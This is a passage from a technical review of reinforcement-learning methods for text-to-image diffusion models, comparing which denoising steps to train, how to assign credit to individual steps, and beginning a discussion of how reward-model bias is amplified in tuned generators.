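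Research papers are weak evidence of what companies put into their products. The most direct statement is in DanceGRPO, where Xue and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that production models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because earlier policy-gradient methods had been unstable at large scale. Companies were therefore already using reward and preference training, but with methods that learn from fixed pairs of images or train only the late steps. Xue and colleagues named no products and wrote before group comparison was widely used, so we can't tell from their remark how many later releases adopted the newer methods.

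## Mid-2025 to 2026: choosing which steps to train

Flow-GRPO trains on every denoising step, and DanceGRPO usually trains on a random 14 of 25. From July 2025, other researchers tried to choose the steps deliberately, to save computing time and to get a clearer signal from the single final score. Several concluded that training should make more use of the early steps, while one group concluded that it should skip them. Both sides report faster learning and better images.

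### Random steps in a moving window

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains FLUX with 25 denoising steps but adds fresh noise at only four consecutive ones. The other 21 steps use the usual deterministic sampler and are left out of training. The window of four starts at the noisiest steps and moves one step later every 25 rounds, so training shapes layout first and detail later.

All images for a prompt start from the same noise, as in DanceGRPO, so any difference between their scores must come from the four random steps. If every step mattered equally, each trained step would account for 25% of the variance in the score, compared with 4% when all 25 steps are random. This clearer signal could explain much of the gain, wherever the window is. Li and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the two effects:

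| Random steps | Trained steps | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (base model) | 0.313 | 1.088 |
| All 25 | 14 at random | 0.356 | 1.436 |
| All 25 | 4 at random | 0.334 | 1.335 |
| All 25 | First 4 | 0.333 | 1.235 |
| Only the trained 4 | First 4 | 0.354 | 1.580 |
| Only the trained 4 | Window at random positions | 0.365 | 1.513 |
| Only the trained 4 | Moving window | 0.367 | 1.629 |

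Training the first four steps gave an ImageReward score of 1.235 when sampling was random at every step and 1.580 when it was random only at those four. The three versions with limited randomness differed much less from each other, so removing noise from the untrained steps mattered more than choosing which steps to train. The moving window also took about half as long per round as DanceGRPO with 14 trained steps.

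Li and colleagues take the good result for the first four steps as a sign that early steps contribute disproportionately. But they did not test a window fixed on the late steps, so the comparison cannot show that early steps are a better choice than late ones.

### Branching at one step

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes only one step at a time random. The sampler runs without noise up to that step, draws six noises there, and finishes each image without further noise. Any difference between the six scores then comes from that step. The method repeats this for every step, with four starting noises per prompt, and compares each image only with others from the same starting noise. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that the method resembles "vine" sampling, which reduces the variance of estimates and dates back to trust region policy optimization in 2015.

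Branching also shows how much each step can change the result. Over 200 prompts, PickScores varied most for branches at the first three steps and hardly at all for branches near the end. This is the main evidence for concentrating training on early steps, but part of the difference comes from the sampler. It adds far more noise early than late, and He and colleagues found that the spread of scores closely followed the noise level. If the noise were the same at every step, the difference between early and late steps might be smaller.

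Their second change multiplies each step's term in the training objective by that step's noise level, $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$. They describe this as giving priority to the early steps. In fact it mostly removes a bias towards the late ones. Multiplying the noise level by $w(t)$, the weight that Flow-GRPO's sampler already gives each step, yields

$$\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;w(t)=\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\Big)\Delta t$$

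where $a$ is the constant in Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. Steps of equal length therefore count equally, the same balance that PCPO and *GRPO-Guard* reach by other routes. The early steps get more weight than in Flow-GRPO, but no more than the late steps.

The correction matters especially with branching, because the method normalises the scores at each step separately. Without the noise weights, a late step that changes the score by 0.001 would count as much as an early step that changes it by 0.1.

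With TempFlow-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 updates, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. TempFlow-GRPO passed 0.95 after about 2,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed 5,600 to reach it. At 3,800 updates, the methods differed most on object position, where TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.99 and Flow-GRPO 0.83. After 1,200 updates, the weights had contributed most, raising the score from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching added about 0.05 and comparing images from the same start added about 0.02.

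Comparing training speed by number of updates favors the method, because branching at every step requires more sampling per update. On PickScore, however, it also learned faster per hour of processor time.

*Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared early with late branching more directly. Its trajectories split like a tree, and each early step gets the average score of all the images that descend from it. The tuned model scored 0.938 for spelling requested text when the tree split at the second and fourth of ten steps, and 0.903 when it split at the third and seventh, with the same number of finished images. Scores for text colour and general preference differed by less than 0.01. The number of branches at each split also differed between the trees (three then two, or two then three), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

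### Early steps in preference pairs

Diffusion-DPO trains on finished images with noise added, so it has no trajectory to branch, but researchers can still choose which noise levels to train on. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a tuned model separated the preferred image from the rejected one at each noise level, using 5,000 image pairs. The model did worst at the noisiest levels, which correspond to early steps. They concluded that these levels needed more training, so they sampled them more often and gave them more weight in the loss.

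Emphasizing the early steps made Stable Diffusion 1.5 worse on its own. PickScore fell from 21.36 to 21.10, and ImageReward halved from 0.32 to 0.16. The emphasis helped only when training also regularly replaced the fixed base model in the DPO loss with a recent copy of the model being trained. That replacement alone raised PickScore to 21.88, and emphasizing the early steps then added 0.05. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the emphasis may not help by itself, so the paper is weak evidence for training early steps more.

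The signal may also be weak because heavy noise makes the preferred and rejected images look nearly the same. If the images differ only in detail, the model has little to learn at that noise level, and extra training there mostly adds randomness to its updates.

### Saving on feedback

A 2026 workshop paper, *Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF*, asks which steps to emphasise when every score is expensive. It treats the advantages $A_k$ of the steps as independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances $v_k$. If only their total $A$ is known, the best guess for one step is

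$$\mathbb{E}[A_k\mid A]=\frac{v_k}{\sum_i v_i}\,A$$

If one step's effect on the score has three times the standard deviation of another's, it should get nine times the credit. This makes the gradient less noisy than uniform credit does, but steps with little effect then get little training, even where they could improve the picture.

Branching experiments showed that $v_k$ falls steadily from early to late steps. Measuring it throughout training would require scoring too many images, so the method instead uses the squared distance that the noisy image moves at each step. It also saves the recent trajectories with the most extreme scores and trains on them again. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 20 steps, the two changes together made training two to six times as efficient in its use of scored images. With 4,000 scored images, the method reached an ImageReward of 0.71 on animals not in the training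 prompts, compared with 0.53 for DDPO and 0.48 for the base model.

The scores came from reward models and file sizes, not people, so the reduction in human feedback is an extrapolation. In a side experiment more relevant to the dispute, simple bell-shaped weights worked best when they emphasized the early steps, less well when they emphasized the middle steps, and worst when they emphasized the late steps.

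### The case for skipping early steps

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Do Less, Achieve More*. At early steps the image is unstable and many random steps still separate it from the final reward, so the reward is a poor guide to what those steps did. At late steps the reward has almost stopped changing, and further training exploits small details. They therefore train only on a stretch of steps in between.

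AdaScope uses the clean-image estimate to choose which stretch of denoising steps to train. Training starts at the step where the estimate's match to the prompt, measured by CLIP, begins to change at a steady rate, and stops at the step where the estimate's reward begins to do the same. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the stretch ran on average from step 5.3 to step 31.8. With the 50 steps usual for DDPO, this would leave out about five steps at the beginning and 18 at the end.

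Their theory does little to settle which steps to train. They prove that successive noisy images become more alike as sampling goes on, and therefore that early steps are the most uncertain. He et al. agree, but give this uncertainty as their reason to train those steps. The final score is a noisy signal for an early step, but branching can reduce the noise, and the noise should be weighed against the improvement the step could bring.

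The experiments are stronger, because they compare models at the same reward. The table shows the time each method needed to reach a beauty score of 7, with and without AdaScope. It also shows LPIPS, which measures how different images look to a neural network and is higher when there is more variety:

| Method | Hours without | Hours with | LPIPS without | LPIPS with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 5.2 | 0.581 | 0.672 |
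| DPOK | 14.8 | 7.0 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 13.5 | 0.620 | 0.665 |
| TDPO | 9.5 | 4.4 | 0.412 | 0.604 |

Variety was also higher for all four methods when they trained on PickScore up to a score of 22. These are the best measurements of variety in the dispute, but they do not show whether leaving out the early steps or the late ones helped. Yan and colleagues compared AdaScope with training on fixed ranges of steps that started between steps 0 and 10 or ended between steps 30 and 40. AdaScope learned fastest, but they did not report how variety changed with the starting step, so the benefit could come entirely from leaving out the late steps.

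The same group published a more elaborate version in August 2026. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, use the preference score only in the middle of sampling, together with a bonus for exploration. Late steps get a reward for stability. Early steps get a reward for moving away from the starting noise:

$$r_t=\lambda_t\,\lVert x_t-x_T\rVert^2$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ grows with the signal-to-noise ratio, so this reward is close to zero at the very first steps. The reward also does not depend on image quality. The reported average gains of about 27% in reward and 8.5% in variety are for all three stages together.

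### Why robots may be different

Robotics offers some support for training late steps. In *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) tuned diffusion models that turn a robot's observations into a short sequence of movements in up to 100 denoising steps. They kept a frozen copy of the model for the early steps and trained a second copy on only the last few. This was faster and needed less memory than training every step, and final performance was the same.

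This may not carry over to images, for several reasons. A short sequence of movements takes far fewer numbers to describe than an image, and the robot's observations already rule out most of the alternatives. A late denoising step can therefore probably still correct a poor movement, whereas an image's layout has settled by then. The robot also observes the result of each sequence and can correct a mistake in the next, but an image generator has only one attempt at each image. Finally, variety matters less for a robot, which can do its job by picking up a cup the same way every time, than for an image generator, which has collapsed if it always draws the same cup.

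### Comparing the evidence

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

| Study | Main base model | Steps in training | Rewards | Emphasis | Variety of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | FLUX | 25 | Human preference | Early, then later | No measure in the main results |
| He and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 10 | Objects and positions, preference | Earlier than Flow-GRPO | No measure in the main results |
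| Lyu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 10 | Spelling, text colour, preference | Early | No measure in the main results |
| Kang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No trajectory | Human choices | Early | No measure in the main results |
| *Selective Timestep Weighting* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20 | Beauty, preference, file size | Early | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | At least 40 | Beauty, preference, file size | Middle | LPIPS, Inception Score |

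Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "early". On a 50-step schedule, AdaScope would train from about 10% to 64% of the way through sampling. In He and colleagues' test, the spread of scores was widest in the first 30% of steps. The two ranges overlap, so the dispute concerns roughly the first tenth of the trajectory. This comparison is loose, because the same fraction of the steps can mean different noise levels in different models.

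Differences in what the rewards measure explain some of the rest. He and colleagues' largest lead was in position, which depends on layout. In the MixGRPO results, training only the first four steps gave a higher ImageReward score than training a randomly placed window, but a lower HPS v2.1 score. Li and colleagues say that ImageReward emphasizes how well the image matches the text and that HPS v2.1 measures aesthetics. We would expect this pattern if early steps control content and later ones control finish, though the differences are small. AdaScope's main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not include a reward for layout, which skipping the first steps should harm most.

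The file-size rewards do not fit this explanation. They depend heavily on texture, yet *Selective Timestep Weighting* found that emphasizing early steps still worked best for them. This may be because a model can shrink a file by leaving the background empty, which changes the layout. However, Barceló and colleagues got larger files on faces by starting training partway through the trajectory. The distinction between layout and texture therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

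The studies that favour training early steps mostly show that a score rises faster, while the study that favours skipping them also shows that more variety survives at the same score. Both findings could be right. If early steps have the most influence on the picture, training them is the quickest way both to raise the reward and to make all the pictures alike. Lyu and colleagues found that early branches looked more varied than late ones, but this describes the images available for comparison during training and doesn't show that the finished model keeps the variety.

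### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would change only which steps get trained. It could divide the trajectory into early, middle and late bands by noise level, and train one band or all three. Each trained band would have its own LoRA weights, so that training on late steps didn't also change the early ones. The base model would run everywhere else, much as Ren and colleagues did with their frozen copy. Every run would branch at one step at a time and use the same number of scored images, so that the sampler didn't give any band a clearer signal. The runs should use both Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and DanceGRPO's constant one, because the amount of noise affects how important a step appears.

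Three rewards would be enough to start with: GenEval's position test, a sharpness score computed on small patches so that layout hardly affects it, and a general preference score such as HPS v2.1. Four choices of steps, three rewards and five random seeds make 60 runs for each base model and noise schedule. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium would cover the models each side usually uses.

The models should be compared at equal reward rather than after equal training. At several reward levels, each model would generate a hundred images for each new prompt. The Vendi score would measure the variety of the images, and for prompts about people, counts of perceived gender and skin tone would show whether the mix had changed. Human raters would check whether higher reward scores still meant better pictures.

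If the early steps are the most important to train, a model trained on the early band should reach a given position score first, and one trained on the late band may never reach it. If Yan and colleagues are right, the model trained on the early band should improve slowly even on position, and training all three bands should work worse than training only the middle one.

For variety, the most useful comparison is between the early and middle bands under the preference reward. The late band will keep its variety of layouts regardless, because the base model supplies them. If the early band loses more variety than the middle band at the same score, that is a good reason to skip early steps. If both lose the same amount, the reward is the more likely cause, as Jena and colleagues argued, and skipping early steps would not prevent the loss.

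## 2026: estimating what each step contributed

A method that trains only some of the denoising steps can still give them all the same score. Between May 2025 and September 2026, five papers tried to estimate how much each step contributed. The ideal weight for a step is its advantage, the change it makes to the value of the noisy image. Some earlier methods trained a separate network to predict that value. The newer methods don't use such a network, and most of them finish denoising the noisy images and score the results.

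### Dividing one score by progress

The cheapest method keeps the final score and divides it among the steps. Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CoCA*, measure how closely each noisy latent (the compressed form of the image that the model works on) resembles the finished one:

$$q_t=\frac{\langle x_t,x_0\rangle}{\lVert x_t\rVert\,\lVert x_0\rVert},\qquad w_t=\frac{q_{t-1}-q_t}{q_0-q_T},\qquad r_t=w_t\,r(x_0,c)$$

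Here $q_t$ is the cosine similarity to the finished latent, $w_t$ is the step's share and $r_t$ is its part of the final score. If the similarity rises from 0.1 to 1 over the whole trajectory, a step that raises it from 0.40 to 0.49 gets a tenth of the score. CoCA averages the similarity over blocks of five steps because single steps fluctuate. The method needs no extra sampling or scores.

CoCA also has to normalise the scores for each prompt before dividing them among the steps. Without this, training lowered the beauty score to 4.11, below the base model's 5.57. This is probably because beauty scores are always positive, so even a bad image's steps would get positive credit, and the size of that credit would depend more on each step's share than on the image.

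The main weakness is that a step can move the latent closer to the finished one without improving the image. If one step bends the rim of a cup and a later step repairs it, both can bring the latent closer to a high-scoring image, and both get positive credit. The noise schedule must also account for much of each share, since a very noisy latent hardly resembles any finished one. Still, Liao and colleagues found that the shares varied between prompts, and CoCA did better than three fixed schedules that favoured the early steps.

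The CoCA paper argues that dividing the score among the steps leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, because the shares add up to the original score. That is true if every step trains on the total, but then dividing the score has no effect. The paper's derivation drops the shares of earlier steps from each step's weight. This leaves the average gradient unchanged only if those shares were fixed before the step took place, but they depend on the finished image. CoCA's gradient is therefore probably less noisy but somewhat biased.

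In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, CoCA learned 25 to 100% faster per scored image than DDPO and the other baselines. Its beauty score reached 7.58, compared with 7.11 for DDPO and 7.30 for TDPO, the 2024 method with a learned critic. On animals outside the training list, CoCA scored 7.41, DDPO 6.83 and TDPO 7.27. Adding CoCA to DanceGRPO helped less. With HPS v2 as the only reward, it raised the HPS v2 score from 0.371 to 0.372. With both HPS v2 and CLIP as rewards, it raised the HPS v2 score from 0.325 to 0.338 and the CLIP score from 0.397 to 0.410.

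### Finishing the image at every step

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, measure improvement directly. The model generates an image with the random sampler. Then, from every noisy image along the way, the ordinary noise-free sampler runs to the end, and the reward model scores the result. With $R_t$ for the score of the image finished from $x_t$, a step's reward is the gain

$$\Delta R_t=R_{t-1}-R_t$$

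A step that lowers the score gets a penalty, even if the finished picture is good. The gain is the advantage of taking one random step and then continuing without noise. It is a sensible target because people normally use the trained model without added noise.

DenseGRPO compares each gain with the gains of the other images in the group at the same step. The gains also showed that Flow-GRPO's sampler adds too much noise at some steps. At the second-last of ten steps, the score fell in nearly every trajectory. Comparing gains within the group would then reward the least harmful steps even though they made the image worse. Before training, DenseGRPO therefore adjusts the noise separately for each step, raising it slightly if gains and losses are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

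On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DenseGRPO reached a PickScore of 24.64, against 23.31 for Flow-GRPO. Its lead was smaller on object composition and text rendering. DenseGRPO also beat Flow-GRPO on PickScore with FLUX and at a higher resolution. But its images scored worse on distortion in all three tasks (higher is better): 3.83 against 4.01 after GenEval training, 4.02 against 4.06 after text training, and 4.06 against 4.22 after PickScore training. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a more precise training signal may make it easier to overfit the reward model.

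For a ten-step image, finishing every noisy version takes $10+9+\dots+1=55$ denoising steps on top of the original ten, and produces ten more images to score.

*Stepwise-Flow-GRPO*, from Savani and colleagues, uses the same kind of gain but finishes each noisy image in five large steps, regardless of how many steps remain. That adds 50 steps to a ten-step trajectory, and the sampler can run them in parallel. All images in a group start from the same noise, so each image's gains add up to its final score minus a constant shared by the group.

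The two methods also normalise gains differently. On 256 prompts, Savani and colleagues found that PickScore gains were largest in the early steps and shrank towards the end. DenseGRPO normalises each step separately, so a tiny late gain has the same influence as a large early one. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO preserves the difference by using a single mean and standard deviation for all steps and images. In a direct test, the reward rose more slowly with separate normalisation but ended at a similar level. Errors in the scorer probably explain part of the slowdown. A gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains the errors of both, and at late steps those errors can exceed the real change.

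Training on PickScore with guidance raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.71 using the stepwise method and to 0.68 using Flow-GRPO. Without guidance, both methods ended at 0.60. In a longer run that trained on the GenEval reward, the stepwise method reached 0.87 after 400 hours of processor time, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. When UnifiedReward, a large vision-language model, was the scorer, Flow-GRPO repeatedly diverged but the stepwise method did not.

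With PickScore, the sampling part of each update took 1.8 times as long as in Flow-GRPO. It took 2.4 times as long with UnifiedReward and 3.8 times as long with ImageReward. Savani and colleagues nevertheless report that training reached a given reward in 20 to 40% less total time, because it needed only a third to a half as many updates.

### Credit for later gains

A step can look useless at first and still prepare a later improvement. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, published in February 2026, tries to capture such delayed effects with a method called TP-GRPO. It finishes and scores every noisy image as DenseGRPO does, and most steps again get their own gain. The exceptions are "turning points", where the score begins to move in the same direction as the trajectory as a whole. A turning point gets the entire change from there to the end:

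$$r_t^{\text{agg}}=R_0-R_t$$

Suppose the scores are 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. The first step lowers the score, and the second begins to raise it. The second step's own gain is only 0.05, but because it is a turning point, it gets credit for the whole rise to the final score, $0.80-0.40=0.40$. A step where a rising score begins to fall gets a correspondingly large penalty. The first step has no predecessor, so it counts as a turning point if it moves the score in the overall direction. A stricter version of the rule accepts a turning point only if the score keeps moving in the same direction afterwards, which guarantees that the long-term credit is larger than the step's own gain.

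This rule is doubtful for two reasons. First, it counts some gains twice. In the example, the later steps keep their own gains of 0.15 and 0.20, so the total credit is 0.65 for a trajectory that improved by 0.30. Second, it selects steps in hindsight. The final score minus the value before a step is a legitimate weight when every step gets it, as with DPOK's learned baseline. TP-GRPO gives it only to steps after which the score happened to move in the right direction, so luck in the later steps helps decide which earlier ones get extra credit.

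An accurate value estimate should already include delayed effects, since it predicts how the picture will turn out. Savani and colleagues tried a milder form of long-term credit, in which each step also received a discounted share of all later gains, and found no significant benefit. The TP-GRPO experiments didn't test step gains alone, so the turning points may have contributed little.

Each pair of numbers in the table shows Flow-GRPO's result, then the newer method's, all on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The CoCA results come from Deng and colleagues, who adapted CoCA to flow models. The TP-GRPO results are for the stricter rule. The table gives no results for Stepwise-Flow-GRPO because its training setup was too different to compare.

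| Method | Extra denoising steps per ten-step image | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA | 0 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 23.31 → 23.63 |
| DenseGRPO | 55 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 23.31 → 24.64 |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | 50 | – | – | – |
| TP-GRPO | 55 | 0.967 → 0.973 | 0.958 → 0.965 | 24.02 → 24.67 |

Flow-GRPO's PickScore differs by 0.71 between the two sets of experiments, more than TP-GRPO's lead, so the gains of DenseGRPO and TP-GRPO are not directly comparable. TP-GRPO's advantage is clearer in training speed. Without a KL penalty, it needed about 700 updates to reach the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached in about 2,300, and it also stayed ahead at equal training time. Restricting training to the first eight of ten steps improved the results slightly, while restricting it to the first four made them much worse. In the dispute over which steps to train,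 this supports leaving out only the last few.

### Scores for unfinished images

Calculating each step's gain requires a score for an image that doesn't exist yet. The substitute that takes the least compute is the clean-image estimate, but at early steps this is a blurred average, unlike the finished images that reward models were trained on.

The blur also causes systematic error. If half the possible pictures have the cup on the left and score 1, and the other half have it on the right and score 0, the value is 0.5. Their average has a faint cup on each side and might score close to zero. As sampling sharpens the picture, the score rises whether or not the layout is good, so an early gain may mostly reflect the loss of blur. Comparing images at the same step removes only the part of this error that they share.

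Two experiments suggest that inaccurate step-level credit can be worse than no step-level credit. When Liao and colleagues assigned credit using scores of the clean-image estimate instead of similarity, the beauty score reached only 6.68, compared with 7.11 for DDPO and 7.58 for CoCA. Deng and colleagues found that training on gains calculated from one-step estimates worked less well than using Flow-GRPO's single shared score.

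CoCA avoids the problem by scoring only finished images. DenseGRPO and TP-GRPO run the sampler to the end. In DenseGRPO's tests, 20 updates took 11 hours of processor time with one-step estimates, 13 with two-step estimates and 19 when the sampler ran to the end. Running it to the end still gave the best results for the same training time.

Savani and colleagues use five steps as a compromise. In the main text, they say that one to three steps give noisy scores and harm training, but in an appendix they report similar results with two, five and eight steps. Given DenseGRPO's results, one step is probably too few, but the best number above that is uncertain.

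They also changed the random sampler, because Flow-GRPO's leaves visible noise in the finished images. With $\hat x_0$ for the clean-image estimate, $\hat\varepsilon$ for the predicted noise and $s=t-\Delta t$ for the next noise level, the new update is

$$x_s=(1-s)\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{s^2-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\varepsilon+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

It removes just enough of the predicted noise that adding the fresh noise keeps the total at $s$. This made both Flow-GRPO and the stepwise method learn faster, and the stepwise method kept its lead.

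A full completion avoids the blur but shows only one possible outcome. The noise-free and random samplers produce the same overall distribution of images, but from a particular noisy image the noise-free sampler gives a single picture, whose score can be far from the average over the pictures the random sampler could have produced. The TP-GRPO paper incorrectly treats that score as the average.

Deng and colleagues checked their estimates by plotting the scores of several trajectories, and reported that the ranking of the images stayed the same throughout. In the other two papers' plots, the scores oscillate and the ranking changes. A stable ranking would support the estimates, but it would also mean that the starting noise had largely decided which image was best, leaving little credit to assign to the steps.

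### A separate schedule for each reward

Training often combines several rewards, such as one for spelling and one for general preference, with fixed weights. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, September 2026) keeps each reward's total weight but varies how that weight is spread over the steps. It builds on DiffusionNFT, which adds noise back to finished images and trains on them, so a "step" here is a noise level.

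For each reward, they start from the expected final reward of a noisy image divided by the average reward for the prompt:

$$\rho_t(x_t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)\mid x_t,c]}{\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)\mid c]}$$

The numerator is the value of the noisy image. In pure noise the ratio is 1 everywhere, because nothing yet separates good pictures from bad. As the image forms, the ratio rises above 1 for promising images and falls below 1 for poor ones. Chen and colleagues summarise this spread with a Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. In the version they use for training, it reduces to

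$$D_t=\ln\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t^2\big]=\ln\big(1+\mathrm{Var}(\rho_t)\big)$$

Suppose half of a model's pictures score 1 and half score 0. Halfway through, half of the noisy images have an expected score of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. Dividing these by the average score of 0.5 gives ratios of 1.6 and 0.4, so $D_t=\ln1.36\approx0.31$. At the end the ratios are 2 and 0, and $D_0=\ln2\approx0.69$. $D_t$ therefore rises by 0.31 in the first half and 0.38 in the second. They prove that $D_t$ never falls as noise decreases, so no step has a negative gain. The gains add up to $D_0$.

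To turn gains into weights, the method rescales each reward's gains to an average of 1 and takes their exponentials. It then scales the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn until each reward has its chosen total and each step has the same total. Here is an invented example with two equally important rewards:

| | Early step | Middle step | Late step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, layout reward | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
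| Gain, beauty reward | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Weight, layout reward | 0.256 | 0.167 | 0.077 | 0.5 |
| Weight, beauty reward | 0.077 | 0.167 | 0.256 | 0.5 |
| Total weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

Scaling the rows alone would have given the three steps totals of 0.41, 0.27 and 0.32. The fixed column totals give every step the same amount of training, so ReCAST changes only the mixture of rewards at each step. If all the rewards had the same gain curve, the weights would be constant.

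A picture with a good layout and ugly details might score 0.9 for layout and 0.2 for beauty, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. Fixed weights give it a nearly neutral 0.55 at every step. The weights in the table give it 0.74 at the early step and 0.36 at the late one, so training moves the model towards the picture's layout and away from its details. DiffusionNFT can't do this with a single score per image.

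### Estimating the curves

To estimate the gains, Chen and colleagues took eight images for each of 80 prompts from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, and added noise up to each level. The base model then restored every noisy image 16 times, and the reward models scored the results. Scoring finished images avoids blur, and averaging over 16 of them avoids relying on a single outcome. In effect, the curves show how much of a good image's score remains after it is restored from each noise level. Sclocchi and colleagues used similar round trips to find when an image's class settles, but with a classifier instead of a reward model.

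Chen and colleagues first tried images from the base model itself, as the definition requires, but the curves were jagged, even with 16 times as much sampling. The total $D_0$ for PickScore was 0.001, compared with 0.209 for images from GPT Image. By the formula above, 0.001 means that scores vary by about 3% around their average, which is plausible for PickScore, though Chen and colleagues attribute the low figure to the base model producing too few good pictures. The larger figure probably measures how much higher GPT Image scores than the base model instead. They acknowledge that their curves are biased estimates, but the shape doesn't depend much on the choice of generator. Curves from Google's Nano Banana Pro had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 with the originals.

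A curve for ten steps takes about 15 hours of processor time to compute, and one for 25 steps takes about 90. That is more than twice the 37 hours of the text-training run that uses it, although several runs can share one curve. Training itself takes no longer than with fixed weights. The method also uses the original curves throughout training, so the weights can become outdated. By the end of one run, only 3% of the original total gain remained.

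### ReCAST's results

Chen and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP similarity, HPS v2 and PickScore, then added a fourth reward for either text accuracy or GenEval. They compared ReCAST with fixed weights for five different balances of the rewards and three random seeds, which makes 15 pairs of models for each added reward. Four other scorers, which had no part in training, judged the results:

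| Measure | Text: fixed | Text: ReCAST | Pairs won | GenEval: fixed | GenEval: ReCAST | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined training reward | 2.867 | 2.920 | 11 | 2.881 | 2.878 | 7 |
| ImageReward | 1.422 | 1.482 | 13 | 1.198 | 1.289 | 9 |
| Beauty | 5.486 | 5.578 | 12 | 5.864 | 5.968 | 10 |
| HPS v3 | 12.74 | 13.14 | 11 | 8.02 | 8.58 | 10 |
| UnifiedReward 2 | 3.154 | 3.176 | 11 | 2.671 | 2.705 | 9 |

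The results with the text reward are fairly convincing. PickScore improved in all 15 pairs, though text accuracy rose only from 0.893 to 0.900, a gain well within the variation between seeds. A vision-language model picked ReCAST's image in 57% of comparisons.

The GenEval results are weaker. The training rewards tied, and winning nine or ten of 15 pairs could easily be chance. The lead in ImageReward shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.02 without one balance of rewards, where the fixed-weight models averaged only 0.990 and varied widely between seeds. Both methods also left HPS v3 below the untuned model's 9.19, so better timing did not prevent the GenEval reward from harming general quality.

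In a test with the text reward and one seed, about two-thirds of the improvement came from varying the weights over the steps, and the rest came from fixing the column totals.

### When rewards become informative

In ReCAST's curves, GenEval, text accuracy and ImageReward gained most of their information near the noisy end, while gains for CLIP similarity, HPS v2, PickScore and the beauty score were spread much more evenly. The curves support the usual expectation that a layout reward can score an image early, but not the expectation that a beauty reward can do so only when the image is nearly finished.

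On the text prompts, with 25 steps, the gain peaked at the ninth step for text accuracy and CLIP similarity and at the eleventh for HPS v2 and PickScore. This order fits the expectation, but the peaks are only two steps apart and all come before the halfway point. The beauty score's peak is at the clean end for low divergence settings and near the noisy end for higher ones, including the one Chen and colleagues used.

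Much of the gain also came from the early steps in the other measurements. PickScore gains in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO were largest in the first steps, and Liao and colleagues found that the beauty score levelled off in the later ones. These results weaken the idea that early steps control content and late steps control attractiveness. People may care more about composition, lighting and colour than about texture. Also, many of these scorers are versions of CLIP, which processes a smaller copy of the image and may miss fine detail.

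If general preference scores already distinguish between images at early steps, they can also influence the features decided at those steps, including the perceived gender of a person in the picture. Assigning credit to each step more accurately would then strengthen the effect of any preference in the reward model for one kind of face. The main results of all five papers measure reward and image quality, but not variety or who appears in the images.

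## October 2025 to late 2026: audits find bias in the reward models

More accurate credit assignment makes a model follow its reward more closely, including any bias in the reward. Between October 2025 and October 2026, three studies tested whether common reward models score images of some people higher than images of others. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender and ethnicity bias from human choices through reward models to tuned video generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on still images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) focused on attractiveness. All three found that scores depend on who is in the picture, though their results sometimes differ on whose images score higher.

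### How a small difference in score grows

A slight difference in score between two groups of people can become a large difference in how often a tuned model draws them. If training maximises a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $b$, the best possible model is

$$p^*(x\mid c)\ \propto\ p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/b\big)$$

Training multiplies the probability of each image by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward score. DPO uses the same result, solved for the reward instead of the model, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof.

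Suppose the base model draws two groups equally often, and images of the first group score $d$ higher but are otherwise just as varied. The base probabilities cancel, and the odds of drawing the first group become

$$\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})}=\exp(d/b)$$

With a gap of $d=0.1$, the result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty strength $b$ | Odds | Share of the first group |
|---|---|---|
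| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
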